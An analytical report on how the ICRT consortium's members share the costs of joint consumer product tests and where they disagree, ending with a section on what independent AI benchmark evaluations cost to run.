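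It would matter much more if a large member waited. Without the British member, the German member's bill would rise from €23,640 to about €34,615. If the British member could buy the results for its 20 machines later for less than €11,640, it would save money by waiting. The German member would have the same reason to wait, and the test might never start. ICRT can prevent this by charging large latecomers at least what they would have paid at the start, and preferably more, because the members that joined on time took the risk that nobody else would. Szarek does not report what A and B members pay to publish a test they stayed out of, so it is unclear whether ICRT does this.

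Large members have other reasons not to wait. A latecomer can publish only the models its partners chose, which might not include some of the 20 machines the British member wanted. The same organizations plan tests together every year, so one that regularly held back could expect its partners to do the same. ICRT's many continuous tests suggest that waiting has not stopped its members from testing together, though it may have prevented some tests that nobody outside ICRT has heard of.

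### What large members get for paying more

Whether large members subsidize small ones depends on what you compare their payments with. If the three members in the example split the cost of their 15 shared machines equally, each would pay €6,000. The Polish member pays €720, so by this standard it receives a subsidy of €5,280.

But the German and British members would have tested those 15 machines even if the Polish member had not joined, and its €720 reduces their bills by €360 each. They are better off with it as long as it does not take their readers or much of their staff's time. This is why the ban on free publication matters so much to the cost rule. The other members would not welcome a small member that paid €48 for a result and could then give it away to their subscribers.

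Small members may pay more relative to their size. Stiftung Warentest's coefficient in 2010 was 12 times Pro-Test's, while ICRT's largest members have more than 500 times as many subscribers or members as its smallest. If an organization with 10,000 subscribers paid €48 for a result and one with a million paid €576, the small organization would pay more than eight times as much per subscriber. But a member whose online readers register without paying could have a large audience and a low coefficient, if ICRT still counts only paying users, as it did in 2010.

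A members also pay most of the membership fees. ICRT still seems to have six A members, as it did in 2011. Which? owned 17 per cent of ICRT in 2025, about a sixth, and the directors Endole lists are from the same six countries as the organizations Szarek named. At the 2021 rates, six A members would pay about €860,000 a year. The other 25 shareholders would pay between €150,000 (if all were C members) and about €826,000 (if all were European B members), so the A members' share would be between 51 and 85 per cent.

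A members' votes do not fully reflect how much they pay. They had six votes each in 2021 and paid about €23,900 per vote, while C members paid €6,000 per vote. In 2011 the six A members had 36 votes in the General Assembly. The other 39 members had at least 39 votes, so together they could outvote the A members.

The other members may no longer be able to outvote a united group of A members, because ICRT has lost small members. If the voting rules have not changed, the six A members still have 36 votes, and the other 25 shareholders have only 25 unless B members have more than one each. If each B member has two votes, the others could outvote the A members only if at least 12 of the 25 were B members.

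The General Assembly can put a test on the timetable, but members need not pay for results they do not want. The participants in each test then agree on the programme among themselves. Small members can have a say in it only if they take part, and C members usually do not. A member does not seem to need a seat on the board to play a leading role in a test. DECOPROTeste supervises the air conditioner test, although Portugal had no director on the board in 2011.

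Large members probably get more influence from their ability to leave a test than from their votes. If the British member in the example objected to the programme and withdrew, the German member's bill would rise by almost €11,000, or 46 per cent. If the Polish member withdrew, the German bill would rise by €360, or 1.5 per cent. The German member therefore has a strong financial reason to accept a change that the British member wants, but hardly any to accept one that the Polish member wants. This would be true even if all three had equal votes.

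It is harder to tell whether large members have used their position to shift costs onto small ones. Between 2010 and 2021 the C fee tripled, while the A fee rose by about a quarter. The board and the General Assembly both help set fees, and A members are strong in both. But the 2010 figures are approximate, and even after the increase a C member paid less than a twentieth of what an A member did. Several small members may have left because of the higher fee or for unrelated reasons.

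In 2011 Szarek proposed letting each C member add 10 to 12 domestic products a year to joint tests free of charge. At the 2009 average of €1,200 per product, this would cost €12,000 to €14,400 a year for each C member, at least twice the fee it paid in 2021. The free quota of results lets C members republish finished tests that other members have already paid for, but Szarek's proposal would require those other members to pay for new measurements of products that few of their own readers could buy.

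## How much does joint testing save, and for whom?

Joint testing makes each published result cheaper, but there is little sign that ICRT's members spend less because of it. They seem to use the savings mainly to publish results on more products. Several members have described this benefit, though hardly any have quantified it.

### The saving on each product

Szarek points out that when two organizations share a test equally, each pays half. Each additional partner saves the others less. Suppose a product costs €1,200 to test, and the members that publish the result are all the same size and so pay equal shares. The second member saves the first €600, a third saves each of the other two €200, and a tenth saves each of the other nine only about €13. So even a joint test with only two participants, as some have, gives those two a large part of the possible saving.

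Szarek still regards the small groups as a weakness. Around 2009, ICRT's members tested about 5,000 products a year, only a little more than twice as many as Stiftung Warentest tested alone. This was a small number for 45 organizations, and Szarek blames the low participation. A test with two participants may serve both well, but the other 43 members gain nothing unless they publish the results later. But the number of products tested understates what members got for their money. If an average of three members published each result, readers in various countries got 15,000 results from the 5,000 products.

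The total saving cannot be calculated because it also depends on how many members publish each result, which is unknown. Testing the 5,000 products cost about €6 million. If two members published each result, testing separately would have cost them €12 million, so sharing saved them €6 million. With four members per result, the saving would be €18 million. These figures assume that every member would otherwise have tested all those products alone, which the small members could not have done.

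Members also pay ICRT an annual fee, which matters little to a large member. If sharing halved the price of the research and testing that Which? bought from ICRT in 2024/25, the same work would have cost Which? about £3 million alone, and Which? saved about £1.36 million after paying its £140,000 fee. A saving of only 9 per cent would have covered the fee. The fee is harder to recover for a smaller member that publishes few results. At a saving of €600 per product, a European B member would need about 55 products a year to recover its 2021 fee of €33,032. Neither calculation includes the time that members' staff spend on meetings and product lists.

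### Tests that Hong Kong could not afford

The clearest figures from a member come from Hong Kong. In 2004 its Consumer Council published 42 product tests, including a record 23 joint tests. ICRT was then spending about HK$3 million a year (roughly US$385,000) on testing mobile phones and HK$2.5 million on digital cameras. Buying and crash-testing one car model for Euro NCAP also cost about HK$2.5 million. Any one of these costs would have exceeded the Council's annual testing budget, according to the Council's *Hong Kong consumers benefiting from record high joint international tests* (2004).

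The Council therefore had less than HK$2.5 million for 42 tests, or under HK$60,000 each. Even if the joint tests had cost it nothing, it could have spent only about HK$130,000 on each of the other 19. Without partners, it would have had to publish far fewer tests or make them much smaller.

Joint testing saved the Council less than HK$3 million on phones, however, because that money paid for phones sold in all the participating countries. The Council could have tested a handful of popular models for its own readers for much less. The car is a better example of the benefit of joint testing, because the Council could not have crash-tested even one on its own.

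The Council also said that Hong Kong lacked the equipment to measure radiation from mobile phones and the expertise for some other tests. Partners can run such tests, but an organization can also hire a laboratory abroad. In 2024–25 the Council published a test of 25 mosquito repellents carried out in Australia, where volunteers put their arms into cages of mosquitoes.

The Consumer Council spent HK$8.4 million on testing and research in 2024–25, according to its audited accounts. Its testing budget in 2004 was less than a third of that, although the newer figure may cover more kinds of work. The Council published 36 tests and four market surveys in 2024–25, covering 889 models, according to its *Improving Product Quality and Safety*. Many were on cheap products such as beer, desk mats, baby clothes and shampoo.

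The Council still has a reason to share tests of expensive products. The Consumer Council's *Promoting Sustainable Consumption* reports that the Council published a joint ICRT test of electric cars that year, when these made up about 70 per cent of newly registered private cars in Hong Kong. The Council did not need a worldwide consortium to test 22 models of wet toilet paper, a cheap product sold in neighbouring cities. It worked with the consumer bodies of Guangzhou and Macao, the first time the three had tested a product together.

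### What members do with the money

Austria's Verein für Konsumenteninformation (VKI), which publishes the magazine *Konsument*, published 105 tests, reports and market surveys in 2022. According to its *Tätigkeitsbericht 2022*, joint testing left it resources for subjects that are hard to share because they differ between countries, such as food, financial services and health. VKI could use an ICRT test of 34 summer tyres because tyres grip the road in much the same way in Austria as in Belgium. A Belgian organization would have no reason to help pay for a comparison of Austrian bank accounts, because its readers don't use them.

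VKI's output fits this explanation. It published 24 items on food, 20 on finance and 19 on health, cosmetics and harmful substances. Together these made up 60 per cent of the total. But VKI does not say how much money it saved, and it would surely have covered some of these subjects anyway.

ICRT is not VKI's only source of savings, since VKI also works directly with Stiftung Warentest, whose articles its readers can understand without translation. Stiftung Warentest's *Jahresbericht 2021* (2021) reports that *Konsument* published the results of 40 of the foundation's investigations in 2020 and 36 in 2021. The number fell to 33 in 2022 and 29 in 2023. If VKI counted the 33 among its own 105 publications, they made up almost a third. Some of these investigations may also have been ICRT joint tests, so it is hard to tell which arrangement saved VKI more.

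Stiftung Warentest has used joint testing to cover more models of the same product. In 2021 it moved headphones, soundbars and wireless speakers into a continuous joint test, and it says this markedly reduced the cost per model for headphones and speakers. Two years later it reported that sharing costs let it choose more products and cover nearly the whole relevant market in many product groups.

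The number of multimedia products the foundation examined fell from 951 in 2021 to 860 in 2022 and 797 in 2023, rather than rising as one might expect. This does not disprove its claim, because the totals depend on which subjects it chose each year. It could easily have covered more smartwatches while testing fewer products of another kind. Without partners, it might have tested even fewer products overall.

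Even a large saving on tests reduces an organization's total spending only modestly. In 2023, staff accounted for 50.8 per cent of Stiftung Warentest's costs, and investigations, excluding staff time, for 11.9 per cent. If joint testing halved those investigation costs, the foundation's total spending would fall by about 6 per cent. In Hong Kong, testing and research made up about 5 per cent of the Council's spending in 2024–25, and staff about two-thirds. Joint testing saves some staff time, but every member still needs people to check what is on sale in its country, understand the measurements and write the articles.

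### Bringing in new organizations

The 2006–09 project for consumer groups in six newer EU countries shows how much help a new organization may need before it can benefit from joint tests. The project helped pay for 18 comparative tests over three years, on products including washing machines, televisions, mobile phones, child restraints, detergents and sun lotions. The Financial Mirror reported that experienced organizations from seven western European countries taught the newcomers how to study a market, choose samples, evaluate results, and publish and sell a magazine.

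The project cost over €5 million in total, or more than €800,000 per country, and the European Commission paid about a third of the total. A C member's annual fee was about €2,000 at the time, so the fee was evidently a very small part of the cost of taking part.

Laboratory bills probably do not explain most of the difference. Around 2009, ICRT's members spent €6 million a year on about 200 joint tests, an average of €30,000 each. At that average, 18 tests would have cost about €540,000. Tests of washing machines and phones must have cost more than the average, but the project also had to pay for training and for launching or improving magazines and websites.

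The Commission expected the organizations to continue after the project as ICRT members, supporting themselves by selling subscriptions. The Czech magazine *dTest*, which had existed since 1992, came closest, though it also received public money. Until 2008 its founder, Ida Rozová, was its only employee. By 2012 it had nearly 25 staff and 54,000 subscribers, and it still appears every month. The project may well have helped, since the growth began while the project was running.

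The results elsewhere are less clear. Poland's Pro-Test was still a C member of ICRT in 2011. In 2025 Euroconsumers, a group of consumer organizations that includes Portugal's DECOPROTeste, expanded to Poland, according to its *Activities 2025 Overview* (2026). The group must have seen room for another consumer organization there, but Pro-Test could have either closed or stayed small. It is also uncertain whether the magazines in Cyprus, Hungary, Romania and Slovenia ever managed without outside support. Only one of the six clearly survived, which is a modest return on €5 million, though the true number may be higher.

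### Would members have done as well outside ICRT?

No study has compared similar organizations inside and outside ICRT, and the available figures come mostly from people with a reason to praise joint testing. The Hong Kong figures appeared in a press release that also called the Council's magazine "truly of great value for money", and ICRT's totals for 2009 come from its own presentation. Even if these figures are accurate, the savings are uncertain, because a member that knows what it paid for a joint test can still only guess what it would have done without one.

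A fair comparison would also be difficult. ICRT admits only organizations that already have some money, independence and technical staff, so its members might well publish more than non-members even if joint testing saved them nothing. Established organizations also sometimes train non-members' staff or let non-members reprint results. In 2009, for example, Stiftung Warentest supported consumer organizations in Russia and Serbia and received visitors from China, Japan, Indonesia and Georgia who wanted to learn how it worked.

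Some members do most of their testing themselves. Australia's CHOICE, which belonged to ICRT in 2011, runs about 60 tests a year, most of them at its own premises in Sydney. An organization with its own laboratories and trained testers pays less for each extra test than one that must hire both, so it has less to gain from sharing. CHOICE may also find fewer partners for products sold mainly in Australia. A small organization, however, could hardly afford to build laboratories like CHOICE's.

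If two magazines want the same measurements of the same washing machine, sharing one test is cheaper than paying for two, unless coordination costs more than the second test. How much members save depends on how often they would have bought the measurements anyway, which is uncertain. Joint testing saves money for a large member that would have bought them, while a small member that would not have gets more to publish but may not spend any less.

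### Publishing a test and commissioning one

Small members get test results cheaply. In 2010 a C member paid about €2,000 a year and could publish at least ten joint tests at no extra charge. If it published ten, each covering 15 products its readers could buy, it got 150 results for about €13 each. At €1,200 per product, those tests would have cost the other members €180,000.

The same €2,000 would not have paid for a test of one detergent sold only in the member's own country. The member could not afford to answer a question that only its own readers were asking, although it could fill a magazine with results that other organizations had chosen to pay for. The number of tests such a member publishes therefore greatly overstates its ability to test products.

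A member with a small budget can sometimes get others to take up its questions. In the early 2000s the Hong Kong Consumer Council was worried about reports of exploding mobile phones, and its proposal became a joint ICRT project. The other members had good reason to share the cost because the phones could also explode in their own countries. They would have had much less reason to help test a detergent sold only in Poland. Working with the Council also let laboratories start testing earlier, since new phones and some other electronic products often reached Asian shops months before they went on sale in Europe or America.

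## Where do national members disagree over methods and priorities?

ICRT's members can use the same laboratory measurements and still disagree about what makes a product good. They also disagree about which products and subjects to test, and whether manufacturers may advertise the results. ICRT leaves most of these choices to its members, particularly those paying for a test. This suits large organizations but does little for a small one whose concerns no other member shares.

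### How one machine can earn two grades

Members that take part in a joint test receive the same measurements, but each can choose its own weighting. If the laboratory finds that a coffee machine is noisy, the machine can still earn a good grade in one country and a middling one in another. Szarek says one benefit of joint testing is that members no longer publish contradictory results for the same product, which is true of the measurements but not necessarily of the grades.

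Documented disagreements between members are hard to find, and in 2011 shoppers had no common database for comparing members' grades. But Hong Kong's Consumer Council publishes enough detail to work out how grades could differ. In 2026 it reported on ten espresso machines that ICRT had arranged to test in Europe. Coffee quality counted for 50 per cent of the overall score, ease of use for 35, noise for 10 and energy efficiency for 5, according to The Standard's *Espresso machine test most deliver but some run hot and cold*.

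Two of the machines tied at 3.5 points out of 5. The Consumer Council gave the De'Longhi Dedica Duo 4 for coffee, 3 for ease of use and 4 for noise. The Philips Barista Brew, which cost more than twice as much, got 3 for coffee, 4 for ease of use, 3 for noise and 2.5 for energy. The table shows their overall scores under the Council's weighting and two invented ones. It assumes an energy score of 4 for the De'Longhi, in line with the Council's favourable description, and rounds to the nearest half point.

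| Weighting | De'Longhi | Philips |
|---|---|---|
| **Published:** coffee 50%, ease of use 35% | 3.65, rounded to 3.5 | 3.33, rounded to 3.5 |
| **Taste first:** coffee 70%, ease of use 15% | 3.85, rounded to 4 | 3.13, rounded to 3 |
| **Convenience first:** coffee 25%, ease of use 60% | 3.40, rounded to 3.5 | 3.58, rounded to 3.5 |

Two magazines could rate the same pair of coffee machines differently without either making a mistake. A magazine for coffee enthusiasts could score two machines that tie in Hong Kong a full point apart. One whose readers mostly want convenience would put the Philips slightly ahead, though rounding would hide the difference.

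Members can also disagree about whether a strength should make up for a weakness. In 2014, the German motoring club ADAC tested winter tyres with Stiftung Warentest (ADAC, 2014). Wet roads counted for 30 per cent of the grade, snow for 20, dry roads for 15 and ice for 10, with the rest going to wear, fuel consumption and noise. ADAC lowered the overall grade if a tyre was weak in one of the main categories, rather than simply averaging the scores, because a tyre that grips very well on snow is still a bad buy if it slides in the rain.

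A similar rule for coffee machines would break the tie in Hong Kong without any change to the weights. If a member capped each machine's grade at half a point above its worst score, the Philips would fall to 3 because of its electricity consumption, which counts for only a twentieth of the average, and the De'Longhi would stay at 3.5. Such a rule seems harsh for coffee machines, though it is easy to defend for tyres, where the worst property can kill someone.

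Some members add survey data to their laboratory results. According to Consumer NZ's *How we test espresso machines*, the organization's overall score combines test performance with brand reliability and owner satisfaction. Consumer NZ surveys thousands of New Zealanders about the brands they own. A machine from an unreliable brand could therefore do well in Hong Kong and badly in New Zealand with the same laboratory scores. The New Zealand score is probably more useful to someone who plans to keep a machine for ten years, but it depends on a survey that a small organization might struggle to pay for.

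A preference that is already part of the test method is harder for a member to undo. In an earlier espresso test, the Consumer Council explained that the laboratory took 67°C as the ideal temperature because of how Europeans traditionally taste espresso. The 2026 test used the same ideal, and the Council criticized a Smeg machine whose coffee came out at about 53 to 61°C. If people in Hong Kong liked their espresso cooler, the Council could rescore the measured temperatures, but not the taste scores, which depend on what the tasters liked. A member that wants different tasters has to say so when the participants agree on the test programme.

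ICRT handles disagreements over grades by offering a common evaluation that members can change. Devex's *International Consumer Research & Testing Institute (ICRT)*, a directory entry, lists developing common evaluation methods among the consortium's aims. The Council labels its espresso grades "ICRT overall rating", so it seems to have used the common version. A common evaluation saves small members the work of designing their own, and large members can still adapt the grades to their readers. This works well for magazines but less well for a shopper who reads two of them, because the articles rarely explain why another country's experts reached a different verdict.

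### Products that differ from country to country

A shared test result is useful only if the tested product is the same as the one sold in shops. Members handle most differences between markets by selecting the products their readers can buy. For example, the Hong Kong Consumer Council's *Performance of Smart Watches and Fitness Trackers* (2025) gives results from a joint test for the 44 models sold locally.

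Members can also add local checks. For the Consumer Council's test of nine televisions, a European laboratory assessed picture, sound and ease of use for ICRT, and Hong Kong's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department appointed a separate laboratory to test safety and energy efficiency. This division makes sense because findings about picture quality in Europe also apply in Hong Kong, while safety rules and energy labels are local. However, it requires either a government department willing to help or money for a second laboratory.

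These methods work less well for products made to a recipe. A manufacturer that changes a television's screen will usually change the model number too, but a shampoo maker can change the formula without changing the packaging. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre compared household and personal care products across the EU and found that 8 per cent had identical packaging but different declared ingredients, according to PEER's *Same pack different ingredients dual quality down in branded EU food*. If that rate held for a joint test of 25 shampoos, about two of the results could be wrong for some of the countries where they were published.

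The researchers found no clear geographical pattern, so a member could not safely rely on samples from a neighbouring country. Comparing ingredient lists costs almost nothing, but two products with the same list can still contain different proportions, which only a laboratory test would detect. The safest remedy is to buy and test a sample from each country, but members would lose most of the saving from sharing tests.

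### Why food was left out, and why cereal was not

Szarek attributed the lack of joint tests of food quality in 2011 to differences between countries, but the size of those differences is hard to establish. The Joint Research Centre's *Framework for selecting and testing of food products* (2018) collects studies in which EU countries compared food from their own shops with the same brands bought mostly in a neighbouring country. In 2017 Slovakia reported differences in 27 of 33 products and Romania in 9 of 29. Hungary reported differences in 49 of 74 products in one set of results that year and 11 of 31 in another.

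The studies disagreed sharply about how much Hungarian food differed from food in neighbouring countries. They may have covered different kinds of food, and the Joint Research Centre says that countries collected samples, tested them and interpreted the data in different ways, so the figures are not fully comparable. It proposed a common method for the authorities that enforce consumer law.

None of the studies graded the quality of the food, and the Centre warns that quality is hard to describe or test. A laboratory can measure how much fat a sausage contains, but whether the sausage is good depends partly on what people expect of one. A German and a Portuguese magazine could therefore disagree about the same sausage from the same factory. With a washing machine, they might disagree about how much each test result should count, but they would at least agree that it should get clothes clean.

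About 30 organizations took part in a worldwide test of breakfast cereals that ICRT's members published in 2008. Cereals probably suited a joint test because the members could compare their nutrients without deciding how they ought to taste. A laboratory measures sugar, salt, fat and fibre in the same way whether the cereal comes from Chile or Denmark. Each organization can tell its readers how much sugar their children are eating and judge the amount by its own country's dietary advice.

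Differences between national recipes would do little harm to such a test if each partner supplied cereal from its own shops. They could even be the most interesting result. An organization that found more sugar in its country's version of a famous brand than in a neighbour's would have a good story and a strong argument to put to the manufacturer. Cereal also suits such a test because a few international companies sell it in many countries, and a box is cheap and can be posted without damage.

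On this reading, Szarek's statement and the cereal test are compatible, because members could compare the composition of food without grading its quality. Her proposals support this reading. She suggested that ICRT extend joint testing to food, starting with products such as drinks and sweets, which companies sell across borders in sealed packets. Bread and fresh meat would be much less promising.

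### Local brands that nobody tests

Members don't disagree about how to test a detergent sold only in Poland, because the laboratory can wash the same stained cloth with it as with any international brand. The only difficulty is the cost, €4,000 to €5,000 in 2010, which the Polish member would have had to pay alone.

Leaving a domestic detergent out of a test steers shoppers towards the brands that were graded. People who take a list of graded products to the shop tend to buy one of them, even if the ungraded brand does the same job for half the price.

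Larger members can deal with this themselves. Keith Kwok of the Hong Kong Council says, in a testimonial for ICRT, that savings from joint tests let it do more testing at the national level. But this requires a testing budget. A C member that only republishes other organizations' results has no savings on laboratory fees to spend on local detergents.

Szarek's proposal to let each C member test 10 to 12 domestic products a year free of charge looks especially expensive at the price of a detergent test. It would have cost €40,000 to €60,000 a year for each C member, or 20 to 30 times the fee that member paid. It would not be surprising if the large members were unenthusiastic. Szarek also suggested seeking national and EU grants, which seems a more realistic way to pay for so many tests.

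A smaller version might be affordable. If every C member could add one domestic product a year, the tests for ten such members would cost the others €40,000 to €50,000, less than 1 per cent of the €6 million that joint testing cost around 2009. Each product would go through the same test as the international brands, so readers could compare them. Testing one Polish detergent a year would let the magazine answer the question its readers asked most often, though shoppers would learn little from it about Polish industry.

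### Who chooses the subjects

The large members have a good case for choosing what ICRT tests, because they pay most of the costs and could do much of the work without the others. Monocle reports that Stiftung Warentest earned €41 million in 2015 and received another €5 million from the German government, and that its tests cost up to €50,000 each. A C member's fees at the 2021 rate would take more than eight years to cover one test at that price.

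The participants in a test also take more risk, because they commit their money before they know whether the laboratory will finish on time or the products will still be on sale, while a C member can wait for the results. It seems fair that the organizations that could lose the money should decide how to spend it, and they have good reason to choose well, since their own subscribers will notice if they don't.

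Small members can reply that the choice of subjects affects them most. Stiftung Warentest can fill its magazine with its own tests, whereas most C members publish little besides joint tests. C members have plenty of joint tests to choose from, but almost every one began as a question that larger organizations wanted answered. Devex also lists helping smaller organizations grow as one of ICRT's aims, and an organization will find it hard to win more readers if it can never investigate what worries the ones it has.

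A small member doesn't have to publish a test it doesn't want, and it would be no better off if the large members tested fewer televisions. But it has no way to get its own question answered when no large member is interested. More votes in the General Assembly would not help much, because the Assembly cannot make anyone pay for a test.

The partners in the 2014 winter tyre test gave votes more weight. European motoring clubs and consumer organizations discussed which tyre sizes to test, and a majority of the partners present decided. They also decided on changes to the method together. The votes committed the partners to substantial spending, since ADAC bought 28 tyres of each of the 32 models, or nearly 900 tyres. A small partner at the meeting could help decide how to spend money that came mostly from other partners.

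Voting is more democratic, but it works best when the partners want similar things. Tyre sizes are easy to vote on because the best-selling ones suit drivers in many countries, and in 2014 the partners tested the two that sold most. A partner whose drivers mostly used a third size would have lost the vote and received results of limited use. If small members could outvote large ones on everything, the large ones could go back to testing on their own, and the small ones would have nothing to publish.

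### Whether manufacturers may advertise a good grade

ICRT's members forbid advertising in their own publications, but they disagree about letting companies mention their test results in advertisements. At one extreme, Hong Kong law forbids publishing advertisements that promote or disparage a product by referring to the Consumer Council's tests, unless the Council agrees in writing, according to an issue of the Council's monthly magazine, *選擇* (2019).

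Companies whose products Austria's VKI has rated "good" or "very good" can buy a badge to use in their advertising for a limited time. Konsument (2026) encourages readers to look for the badges on the shelves. Which? licenses its "Best Buy" endorsement in a similar way. *JURA dominates 2026 coffee machine review* (2026), a press release from the coffee machine maker JURA Australia, announces that CHOICE recommended five of the company's models and gives the 82 per cent rating of one of them.

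Badges bring test results to people who would never subscribe to a consumer magazine, and they reward companies for making good products. They also provide income to organizations that have given up advertising, and a licence gives the organization some control over how companies use its name.

An organization that sells badges earns more if more products do well. VKI sells them only after a test, so a company cannot pay for a good grade in advance. This protects individual tests better than it protects the organization, which still knows that setting a stricter standard for "good" next time would leave it with fewer badges to sell. There is no evidence that VKI or Which? has ever let this influence its standards, but their readers, unlike those in Hong Kong, have to take that on trust.

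In a joint test, one member's policy on advertising results can affect the others. A company barred from advertising its result in one country might be free to quote the same test in another. If the members have weighted the measurements differently, it can choose the most flattering grade. ICRT requires members to prevent misleading use of their advice, but this rule does not settle whether companies should be allowed to advertise results at all.

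Szarek proposed common rules on advertising and possibly a common quality mark. Common rules would be useful and fairly easy to write, although the Hong Kong Council would still have to apply its own law. A common mark would be much harder because the members would have to agree on which products deserved it. The De'Longhi espresso machine might qualify under one member's weighting and fail under another's, so members would have to give up some of the freedom over grades that makes it easy for them to test together. They would also have to decide who kept the income from measurements they had all paid for.

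### Regional groups

Some members have responded to these differences by working more closely with their neighbours. Nordic organizations formed a testing group in 2002, and an Asia-Pacific group first met in 2004. A group for Central and Eastern Europe followed in 2010. It grew out of the EU-funded project that had trained new testing organizations there.

Neighbouring countries tend to have similar shops, weather and habits, so their organizations are more likely to want the same test. ASTM, an American standards body, similarly says in its guidance on testing products across cultures that a company may not need to test in every country in a region where the countries have enough in common, as in the Gulf or Australasia.

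A regional group can also reduce what each member pays to test local brands. Suppose a detergent costs €4,500 to test and is sold in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. If three members with equal cost coefficients publish the result, each pays €1,500, which is still three-quarters of a C member's annual fee in 2010. The group doesn't reduce the cost of testing a detergent sold only in Poland.

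Regional groups help most where members already have some money and their markets overlap, which probably describes the Nordic countries better than Central Europe. The Asia-Pacific group fits less well, since Hong Kong and New Zealand have little in common except their distance from Europe.

Sharing a test only within a region costs members little more than sharing it widely, because the first few partners bring most of the saving. A test that four neighbouring organizations want may serve their readers better than a compromise accepted by twenty.

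### The split between BEUC and Euroconsumers

In November 2025 three large European consumer organizations announced that they were leaving BEUC, the federation that represents consumers in Brussels. BEUC and Euroconsumers (2025) said in a joint statement that Testachats of Belgium, Altroconsumo of Italy and OCU of Spain, all part of the Euroconsumers group, would leave on 1 January 2026. Both sides attributed the separation to different strategies and organizational structures, and said they were ready to cooperate when opportunities arose. BEUC had 45 member organizations in May 2025, according to its *Our members*.

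The statement does not mention ICRT, and there is no public sign that the three have left it. Membership of ICRT is separate from membership of BEUC. BEUC lobbies and ICRT organizes tests, so an organization can disagree with others about how to influence European law and still share a washing machine test with them. Hong Kong's Council takes part in joint tests without belonging to BEUC.

Losing Euroconsumers would affect ICRT's other members more than most departures would. Belgium seems to have one of the six A members, and the group's Portuguese organization runs the air conditioner test. The remaining members would also have to divide the cost of their tests among fewer partners. Euroconsumers says it represents more than seven million people through organizations in six countries, so it could share many tests within the group. But it would lose partners too, including the German, British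 and French organizations that want many of the same products tested, so it has good reason to stay.

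## What do AI evaluations cost, and which costs could be shared?

A consumer organization has to buy the washing machines it tests. An organization that tests an AI system usually accesses it over the internet and pays the developer for each use. It may also have to design the tasks, build the software the system works in, and pay people to attempt the same tasks for comparison.

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. AI evaluators are organizations that run such tests independently of the system's developer. Many of them compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The most expensive benchmarks test AI agents, which take many steps and use tools to complete a task such as fixing a bug in a large program.

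### The parts of the bill

| Cost | What the money buys | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|
| **Tasks** | Writing problems and checking that they can be solved and scored | Once, until the tasks need replacing |
| **Human comparison** | Attempts by people at the same tasks | Once for each set of tasks |
| **Environment** | The software in which the agent works | Once, plus repairs |
| **Running the model** | Developers' fees and computing | For every model |
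| **Grading** | A marking scheme, then the marking itself | Scheme once, marking for every model |
| **Access** | Staff time spent getting permission and working within limits | For every developer, and often every model |

Most published cost figures cover only running the models. Developers charge by the token, a short piece of text, and the evaluator's software counts the tokens, so anyone with the records can work out the bill. Salaries are harder to assign to a single test. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) and *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) both leave hosting and human review out of their totals.

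### Running the model

The organizers of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, publish the cost of each run of one agent on one benchmark. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) uses these records to put the median cost of testing one agent on a set of benchmarks at about $800. The benchmarks cover coding, science, web browsing and customer service. All 242 runs together cost about $46,000, an average of $190 each.

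Costs vary widely around that average. Kassianik and colleagues gave each model three attempts at the 39 hacking challenges in a benchmark called Cybench, and cut off any attempt that cost more than $2.10. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collected the costs of running three leading models on five benchmarks in June 2026. With the most expensive model, one pass through SWE-bench Multimodal, a set of 517 software problems, cost $2,270, and one pass through all five benchmarks cost about $5,700.

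Long tasks cost the most. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 77 tasks, such as repairing a climate-data program or reproducing a published experiment, with three hours allowed for each. Testing all 15 cost about $56,000, more than half of it for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In PaperBench, an agent tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers. Testing one agent that uses an OpenAI model from 2024 costs about $9,500, including grading, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

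| Test | One run covers | Cost per attempt | Cost per run | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cybench** | 39 tasks, three attempts each | $0.26–$0.81 | $30–$95 | Kassianik and colleagues |
| **SWE-bench Multimodal** | 517 tasks | $1.24–$4.39 | $641–$2,270 | Shi and colleagues |
| **PaperBench** | 20 papers | about $475 | about $9,500 | Hugging Face |
| **Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0** | 77 tasks | $3.71–$397 | $285–$30,581 | Li and colleagues |

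(The Cybench figures leave out two models that refused nearly every challenge.)

In Li and colleagues' tests of long tasks, between 83 and 99 per cent of each model's budget went on tasks it never solved. An agent rereads the record of its earlier steps each time it takes a new one, so an attempt becomes more expensive as it goes on. The third hour accounted for 51 per cent of all spending. These estimates ignore the discounts that developers give for rereading the same text, so the actual bills were probably lower.

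The price of a model is therefore a poor guide to the cost of testing it. GPT-6 Astra cost $397 a task in the three-hour tests but about $6 in *Video2World* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build simulations from videos. More expensive models also don't always do much better. On the long research tasks in *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), the best model scored 0.790 and cost $89.90 a task, while another scored 0.772 for $16.50.

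Many of these figures cover only one attempt at each task, which is weak evidence of what an agent can do reliably. According to Hugging Face, an agent that succeeds in 60 per cent of single attempts may score only 25 per cent when it has to succeed eight times in a row. The leaderboard's organizers originally spent about $40,000 on nine models and nine benchmarks. Eight attempts at each task would have cost about $320,000.

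Published costs can also be wrong. Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated 333 of the leaderboard's runs from their token counts and standard prices. The typical figure was right, but one was 11.7 times too high, apparently because the software had counted stored text twice. Ndzomga's $46,000 total may therefore be somewhat too high, though such errors should have little effect on the medians.

### Why cheaper AI has not made evaluation cheaper

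Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, combined test results with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The cost of reaching a given score on difficult science, mathematics and software tests fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year, but the cost of running the best model available rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. The overall cost of benchmarking models stayed flat or rose.

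Both trends are possible because newer models use more computing on each question. If the price of computing falls to a tenth but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computing, the bill rises tenfold.

An evaluator gains little from the falling price, because it needs results for a particular new model and cannot substitute a cheaper one with the same score. Waiting for that model's price to fall seldom helps either, since Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in which a developer changed the price of an existing proprietary model. Their evidence on software tests is thin, with only 13 data points in the main estimate, and they did not cover the newer agent benchmarks. Including those would probably have made the overall rise steeper.

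### Grading and access

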